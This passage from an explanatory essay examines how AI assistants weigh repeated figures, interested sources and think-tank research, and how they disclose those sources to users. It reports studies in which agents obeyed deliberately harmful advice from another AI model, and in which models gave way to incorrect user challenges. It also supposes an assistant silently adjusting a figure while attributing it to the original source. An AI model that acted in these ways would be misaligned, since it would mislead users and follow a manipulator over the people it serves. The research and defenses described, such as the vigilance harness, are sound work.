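When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 models favored it. When it appeared once, they stayed with the government's version, even though two people vouched for the social media one. This is backwards, because only an independent second witness adds evidence. People make a similar mistake. They tend to judge a statement more accurate after hearing it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

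Allied groups often repeat one another's figures. Suppose the Open Enterprise Institute publishes its figure of 900,000 lost jobs and four friendly groups each post a page repeating it. An assistant's search returns all five pages and one paper from the Wage Floor Alliance. With the numbers used earlier, where each organization has an even chance of being reliable, the assistant's probability that the loss exceeds 500,000 should stay at 0.50. If it counted the five pages as independent, it would reach 0.95. If trade unions and local campaigns repeated the Alliance's figure instead, the same assistant would become just as confident that the loss does not exceed 500,000.

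Naming both users on one table nearly removed the effect, so a developer could merge copies before they reach the model. The retrieval software would trace a repeated figure to its origin and pass on a single entry, such as "Open Enterprise Institute, also cited by four other groups". Tracing is easy when the groups paste the same press release and harder when each has rounded or reworded the number. The software would have to keep a page separate if its publisher had redone the calculation, since that page contains new evidence.

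Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the model by telling it to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped but seldom restored the original ranking. They then trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not.

The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79 percent when a government agency's claim conflicted with a claim that had no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. The fix also worked on kinds of sources absent from the training examples. So far it has worked on one small model answering multiple-choice questions, and it preserves the model's original preferences whether or not they are justified.

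### Speakers with something to gain

A language model that ignores copies can still believe an interested party without question. Wu and colleagues tested for this with invented recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. Each came from one of four people, whom the listener had different reasons to trust, and the speaker stood to gain one of four rewards. A language model rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the reward was, and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers put the first two ratings into the rational model of vigilance described earlier and compared its prediction with the third rating.

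They then repeated the exercise with 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, after removing the brand names. The table shows the correlation between the models' judgments and the rational predictions. The ranges cover four wordings of the task, and the last column shows the results when a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives was added.

| Model | Invented recommendations | Real advertisements | Real advertisements, with reminder |
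|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.91 means that the rational model accounts for 83 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's judgments. On the advertisements without the reminder, the highest correlation any model reached was 0.19, which means the rational model accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash only on the invented recommendations, where it scored 0.79. Models trained to reason at length did worse there, with 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

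The materials may explain part of the drop. Every YouTube channel in the sample had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than in the invented cases, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Most of the correlations were also higher for the shortest quarter of the advertisements than for the longest, even with the reminder. This suggests that models may do worse with think-tank reports, which are much longer than advertisements and may list their funders only on the last page.

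These correlations measure whether a model is consistent with its own ratings, not whether the ratings are right. A model that wrongly rated every conservative economist as selfish and discounted their claims accordingly could score close to 1. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply a discount, but someone still has to determine the right discount.

### Agents that follow bad advice

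Newer models have the same weakness when they act as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another AI model sent them advice, which was helpful in some runs and deliberately harmful in others.

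Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67 and 74 percent. Helpful advice raised success by about 20 percentage points and harmful advice lowered it by about 41. Models that did well on their own were not noticeably better at resisting harmful advice.

The agents could recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated the harmful suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful ones 0.54, but they didn't use this judgment when deciding what to do. The same distinction weakens FDD's March 2026 claim that language models cannot currently evaluate whether a source is state-aligned or journalistic. FDD showed that models cite state-aligned outlets, but a model may be able to identify who funds Al Jazeera and still cite it.

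Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that forces the agent to use its judgment. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action with no advice at all. The harness keeps a running estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is. It starts at 0.5, and after a first rating v above zero it becomes

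λ = 0.5 + 0.25v²

A rating below zero lowers λ by the same formula with a minus sign. If the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only if λ is higher than the agent's usual success rate.

The harness raised success under harmful advice by 36 percentage points, twice as much as a simple warning that the adviser might be manipulative. It also lowered success under helpful advice by 17 points, because the formula leads agents to ignore typical helpful advice as well as harmful advice. An agent that usually succeeds 70 percent of the time will follow a new adviser only if it rates the advice above 0.89, and the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54.

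An assistant could use the same separation for policy figures by rating the method of the Institute's paper in one query and writing the answer in another. The results may not carry over fully, because the adviser in these tests knew the right answer and was trying to cause harm, whereas most think-tank staff believe what they publish. The experiments also used only 24 different tasks.

### Skepticism and discernment

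A more skeptical model is not necessarily better at telling good evidence from bad. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the two separately in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro. A simulated user disputed the model's answer to a question, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. If H is the share of correct challenges to which the model gives way, and F the share of incorrect ones, its discernment is

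d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. A model that gives way to 80 percent of correct challenges and 20 percent of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.7. One that gives way equally often to both has a d′ of 0, whether it always yields or almost never does.

The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96 percent of the time, no matter who was right.

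In some conversations, the user backed the challenge by naming a textbook that the models couldn't open. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Five of the seven models, including both GPT-6 models, gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook, and four (DeepSeek and the Ministrals) became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. More forceful wording had little effect. A user who types "a think tank found that it would cost 900,000 jobs" is citing a source much as these users did, so an assistant should find the paper before it changes its answer.

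Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When the user claimed to be an authority, the share of incorrect challenges that persuaded Llama fell from 97 to 11 percent, but the share of correct ones also fell, from 99 to 38 percent. GPT-6 Luna also accepted fewer challenges of both kinds and became no better at telling them apart. An instruction to distrust think tanks could easily have the same effect, making an assistant reject more of their sound figures along with the bad ones.

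### Testing current models on advocacy organizations

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and most used other kinds of sources instead of advocacy organizations.

| Study | Models | Released | Sources in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | Eight from OpenAI, Google and Meta | 2024 or earlier | News outlets |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, two Qwen2.5 models | 2024 | News outlets |
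| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and seven others | 2024–2025 | Invented advisers, YouTube advertisers |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and nine others | 2024–2025 | News outlets, journals, online sellers |
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families | 2024–2025 | Invented agencies, newspapers and individuals |
| Pinto and colleagues | Flagship models of five companies | 2025 | Think tanks |
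| Robinson and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and three others | 2026 | An AI adviser |
| Basta and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro and five others | 2024–2026 | Users who disagree |

Only the AEI study asked about think tanks, and it collected models' opinions without measuring whether they were correct. The other studies used sources that differ from think tanks in ways that could matter. An advertiser is open about wanting a sale, while an advocacy organization usually presents its work as research. Models' training data also contains far more about the *New York Times* than about a small state-level policy institute, so models may have no settled opinion of the institute.

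Some newer models still lean left in what they write, which suggests that they may also favor left-leaning sources. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which 80 percent of GPT-5.5's responses contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases. Companies' models differ and are replaced quickly, which supports the call by Metaxa and Engler (2026) to keep monitoring how AI systems affect politics.

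A developer could test how a current model judges advocacy research by taking a few hundred passages with correct figures from think-tank reports, planting an error in half of them, and showing the model each passage under both the Institute's name and the Alliance's. Suppose the model flags 70 percent of the wrong figures and 20 percent of the correct ones under the Institute's name, but 50 percent and 9 percent under the Alliance's. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes wrong figures from correct ones, is about the same in both cases (1.4 and 1.3), so the model is just more likely to flag any figure under the Institute's name. If it flagged 20 percent of the correct figures under both names and the rates for wrong figures stayed the same, it would be worse at detecting errors under the Alliance's name. Planting errors is much easier than finding real ones, so the developer could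 repeat the test for every new model.

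## What users should be told about the source

A developer who has decided how an assistant should weigh the Open Enterprise Institute's figures still has to decide how much of this the assistant should tell the user. The assistant can disclose four things about a figure, each with a different use.

| What the assistant discloses | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the figure | "The Open Enterprise Institute estimates a loss of 900,000 jobs" | Find the report, and notice when two articles repeat the same estimate |
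| The producer's position and funding | "It campaigns against the rise, and restaurant chains fund it" | Work out which way a slant would run, and recognize a report against interest |
| How the assistant weighted or adjusted the figure | "I subtracted 300,000 because I expect its estimates to run high" | Reject the adjustment or try a different one |
| What the assistant could not check | "The payroll data behind the estimate are private" | See which part of the answer rests on trust alone |

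An assistant can name the wrong producer. The Texas homicide rates in The Philadelphia Inquirer's column came from the Cato Institute, and an assistant that credited only the newspaper would give users no reason to consider Cato's views on immigration.

An assistant can also mislead users if it names the source of a figure but doesn't disclose that it adjusted the number. Suppose it silently lowers the Institute's figure from 900,000 to 600,000 and attributes the result to the Institute's research. A user who also thinks the Institute's figures run 300,000 too high will subtract that amount again and end up at 300,000.

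### How Wikipedia handles biased sources

Under Wikipedia's sourcing guideline, a biased source can be reliable for a particular claim, but editors may need to say in the text whose claim it is. The guideline's examples include introducing Harry Magdoff as a Marxist economist and Barry Goldwater as a conservative Republican.

Wikipedia editors also keep a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, that rates sources that come up repeatedly. The ratings run from generally reliable to generally unreliable, with a middle category for sources that editors disagree about or accept only with conditions. Below these are deprecated sources, which editors should almost never cite for facts, and blacklisted sites, which Wikipedia's software prevents editors from linking to. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, deprecation mainly saves editors from repeating the same argument.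 A source's absence from the list is not evidence that it is good or bad.

Many of Wikipedia's source ratings depend on the topic. In 2024 its editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on American extremism. Editors avoid citing Statista, a company that collects other people's statistics, though they may use it to find the original source.

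The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a left-leaning civil rights group that tracks hate groups, has a good rating for an advocacy organization on Wikipedia's perennial sources list. In a June 2025 copy of the list, editors considered the SPLC generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States, but also biased and opinionated. They wanted its views attributed in the text, especially when it labels something a hate group.

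In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC. Prosecutors accuse it of defrauding donors by secretly paying more than $3 million to informants in extremist groups, as Wang (2026) reports in *Southern Poverty Law Center Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*. The SPLC denies the charges and has asked the court to dismiss them, according to an August article on Techdirt. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that Wikipedia rates as unreliable, complained that Wikipedia's editors kept the SPLC's "generally reliable" rating after the indictment. The charges concern fraud, not the accuracy of the SPLC's data, but they could bear on the data if the payments helped sustain groups that the SPLC then counted.

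Wikipedia's editors have both deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, which is on the right. In January 2025 the Jewish newspaper The Forward reported that Heritage planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors who it believed were abusing their position by publishing antisemitic content (Bri, Svensson Glad and colleagues, *Will you be targeted?*, 2025). Editors opened a discussion the next day and blacklisted Heritage's website a month later.

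Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025) describes the decision. The administrator who closed the discussion cited misleading claims by Heritage about elections, climate and drug regulation, and the risk that Heritage would use links to its site to track editors. Editors can still report Heritage's views when another source discusses them. One editor told the paper that nobody had shown Heritage was carrying out the plan to track editors. Another objected that editors cite the SPLC directly but not Heritage's index of economic freedom, and thought they should cite neither directly.

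Only one of the two reasons for the blacklisting, a record of misleading claims, should make an AI assistant doubt Heritage's figures. The other, a threat to volunteers, is a reason for Wikipedia to block links, but it doesn't affect whether a Heritage estimate of tax revenue is right. An assistant that treated the list as a table of reliability scores would confuse the two reasons.

Wikipedia's editors also penalize sources on the left. They deprecated Occupy Democrats in 2018, and the site's perennial sources list allows citing it for its own opinions but not for facts. Even so, The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia*, which criticizes conservative attacks on the list, concedes that the claim that Wikipedia favors left-leaning sources "isn't entirely baseless". It faults the critics for not asking why. As with the models' ratings of think tanks, the pattern could reflect bias, real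 differences in the sources' quality, or both.

Wikipedia's source ratings strongly affect what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. But anyone who dislikes a rating can read the archived discussion behind it and argue for a change.

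### How often assistants name their sources

AI assistants disclose far less. The *AI News Audit* (2026), by Bridgman and Owen of McGill University, tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on Canadian news stories in February 2026. Without web search, the models showed some knowledge in 74 percent of their answers about stories that predated their training cutoffs. They credited no source in 92 percent of the answers that showed some knowledge.

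Bridgman and Owen then turned on web search for the companies' cheaper models and asked them questions based on 140 recent articles. When the question mentioned no outlet and didn't ask for citations, 52 percent of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini linked to a Canadian site in 69 percent of its answers and named a Canadian source in 2 percent. ChatGPT linked to one in 29 percent and named one in 54 percent. Each of the four models named the outlet that published the article in only 1 to 16 percent of answers.

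When the user named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74 to 97 percent of their answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is a design choice. They are probably right, but this comparison makes naming sources look easier than it is, because the user had already supplied the name. An assistant asked about job losses has to find out for itself that a figure came from the Institute.

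The roughly 14,000 conversations from spring 2025 described earlier also suggest that developers can choose how much their models cite. Overall, 30 percent of the answers cited nothing, and for Gemini the share was 92 percent. But versions of the same company's model varied widely, adding between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page they read. OpenAI's models seemed to cite nearly every page they used, probably because their logs left out pages they had read and not cited.

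Neither audit looked at think tanks specifically. An assistant may often find a think tank's figure in a news article, so it could do well on both audits by citing the article, even if it never mentioned the think tank.

### Does disclosure help?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than those who didn't know.

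The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or they may have raised their figures to offset an expected discount. The Institute might do the same if it knew that every assistant would mention its funders.

The guessers knew which way the advice leaned but not by how much. A user who learns only that restaurant chains fund the Institute is in the same position. It would help more to tell the user that 360,000 of the 900,000 job losses the Institute predicts come from counting workers who would not get a raise.

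Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel obliged to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. Both conditions usually hold when someone reads an AI answer, so this problem probably matters less for assistants.

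Labels may also have no effect. In *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects on News Diet Quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,337 Americans and encouraged a random group of them to install a NewsGuard browser extension that showed reliability ratings next to links in search results and social media. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read, and the labels did not reduce belief in popular false claims. People who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement. The study tested ratings of whole news sites, which don't help readers judge a particular number.

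Experiments with AI answers have mostly tested citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, though people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) found that its 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Neither experiment tested telling users that a source campaigns on the question. Still, if links raise trust among people who never open them, an assistant should put the producer's name and position in the text, where those people will see them.

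### A swap test for labels

An assistant can mention its sources' political positions and still do so unfairly, as in this sentence: "The conservative Open Enterprise Institute claims that the rise would cost 540,000 jobs, but the nonpartisan Wage Floor Alliance found that it would cost 60,000." "Nonpartisan" might be accurate, but it could equally describe the Institute. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so even ideological think tanks that are charities, such as the Heritage Foundation, can call themselves nonpartisan.

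Labeling one side also changes how readers see the other. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose half of an assistant's sources have a stake in the question, and a user believes that the assistant labels 60 percent of those and none of the others. The user should then put the chance that an unlabeled source has a stake at 29 percent, down from 50. If the assistant labels only conservative groups, this inference will make liberal groups look more neutral than they are.

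A simple test is to swap the two organizations, along with their politics and figures, and ask whether the sentence still seems fair: "The progressive Wage Floor Alliance claims that the rise would cost 60,000 jobs, but the nonpartisan Open Enterprise Institute found that it would cost 540,000." Someone who objects to this version should object to the original too. The swap also makes it easier to notice that "found" sounds more credible than "claims", and that the organization mentioned last has an advantage.

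A developer could run the test at a larger scale by inventing pairs of organizations that are identical except for the side they take, then counting how often the assistant mentions each one's position and funding. If it mentioned them in 60 percent of 200 answers about opponents of the rise and 45 percent of 200 answers about supporters, the gap would be about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. With only 50 answers for each side, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

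The organizations in each pair must be alike. The Congressional Budget Office doesn't campaign on the minimum wage, so an assistant can fairly describe it differently from the Institute. A description of what an organization does, such as "campaigns against the minimum wage rise", avoids most arguments about whether it is conservative or merely pro-business.

### Letting users set the weights

An assistant could also let users decide how much weight to give each organization. Developers' published rules already let users ask for a particular viewpoint, and users would at least know about the weights they set themselves. The developer also wouldn't have to choose one set of weights for everyone.

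The risk is that users will give most of the weight to organizations they agree with. Suppose they trust a friendly organization seven times as much as an opposing one, like the biased reader in Gentzkow and colleagues' example. The corrected estimates of 60,000 and 540,000 would then average 480,000 for an opponent of the wage rise and 120,000 for a supporter. Seeing a number the assistant had calculated might make each of them more confident than the organization's own press release would.

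An assistant could reduce this risk by asking users to weight each report based on a description of its method, before they see its result or publisher. It could also show the equal-weight answer, 300,000, next to the user's own.

It would be better still to let users change the disputed assumption, the ratio of job cuts to pay increases, instead of the organizations' weights. A user who picks a value for that ratio makes a claim about employers that other people can test against evidence.

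### Two answers to the minimum-wage question

Suppose a user asks how many jobs the proposed rise would cost. The assistant has corrected both estimates and given the Alliance's figure twice the weight of the Institute's:

(2 × 60,000 + 540,000) / 3 = 220,000

An answer that hides this might read:

> Research suggests the rise would eliminate about 220,000 jobs. Some conservative groups claim the losses would be much higher, but their estimates are disputed.

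An answer that shows it might read:

> My best estimate is a loss of about 220,000 jobs, but it is rough because the two reports behind it differ widely. The Wage Floor Alliance, which campaigns for the wage rise and receives money from trade unions, estimates a loss of 100,000. The Open Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against the rise and receives money from restaurant chains, estimates 900,000. Both count 8 million workers whose states already require the proposed wage. Leaving those workers out lowers the estimates to 60,000 and 540,000. These still differ because the groups make different assumptions about how strongly employers cut jobs when pay rises. I gave the Alliance's figure twice the weight because only the Alliance explains where its assumption comes from. Equal weights would give 300,000. I could not check either assumption because neither group has released its data.

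Both answers give the same estimate, but the "research" in the first is a weighted average of figures from two campaign groups. Neither group published the number 220,000, so a user who searches for its source will find nothing. The second answer names both groups and gives their original figures, so the user can find the reports.

The first answer also fails the swap test. It labels only the opponents, uses "claim" for their statements, and calls their estimates disputed without mentioning that the Alliance's estimate is disputed too. The second answer describes both groups' positions and funding in the same way.

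The second answer explains to a user who has seen 900,000 in a newspaper why the assistant's estimate is lower. Most of the reduction in the Institute's figure comes from a correction that anyone can check against state wage laws, and the rest of the difference depends on the assistant's choice of weights. A user could object to that choice, since an organization can explain an assumption clearly and still be wrong. Because the answer gives the reason for the choice, a user who finds it weak can use 300,000 instead. The user also learns from the answer's last sentence that independent studies of how employers respond to higher wages would help most.

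The second answer is several times as long, and many users will read only its first sentence. That sentence includes the two corrected estimates as well as the average, so even those users learn how uncertain the number is. A voice assistant could read out only that sentence and give the rest if the user asks.
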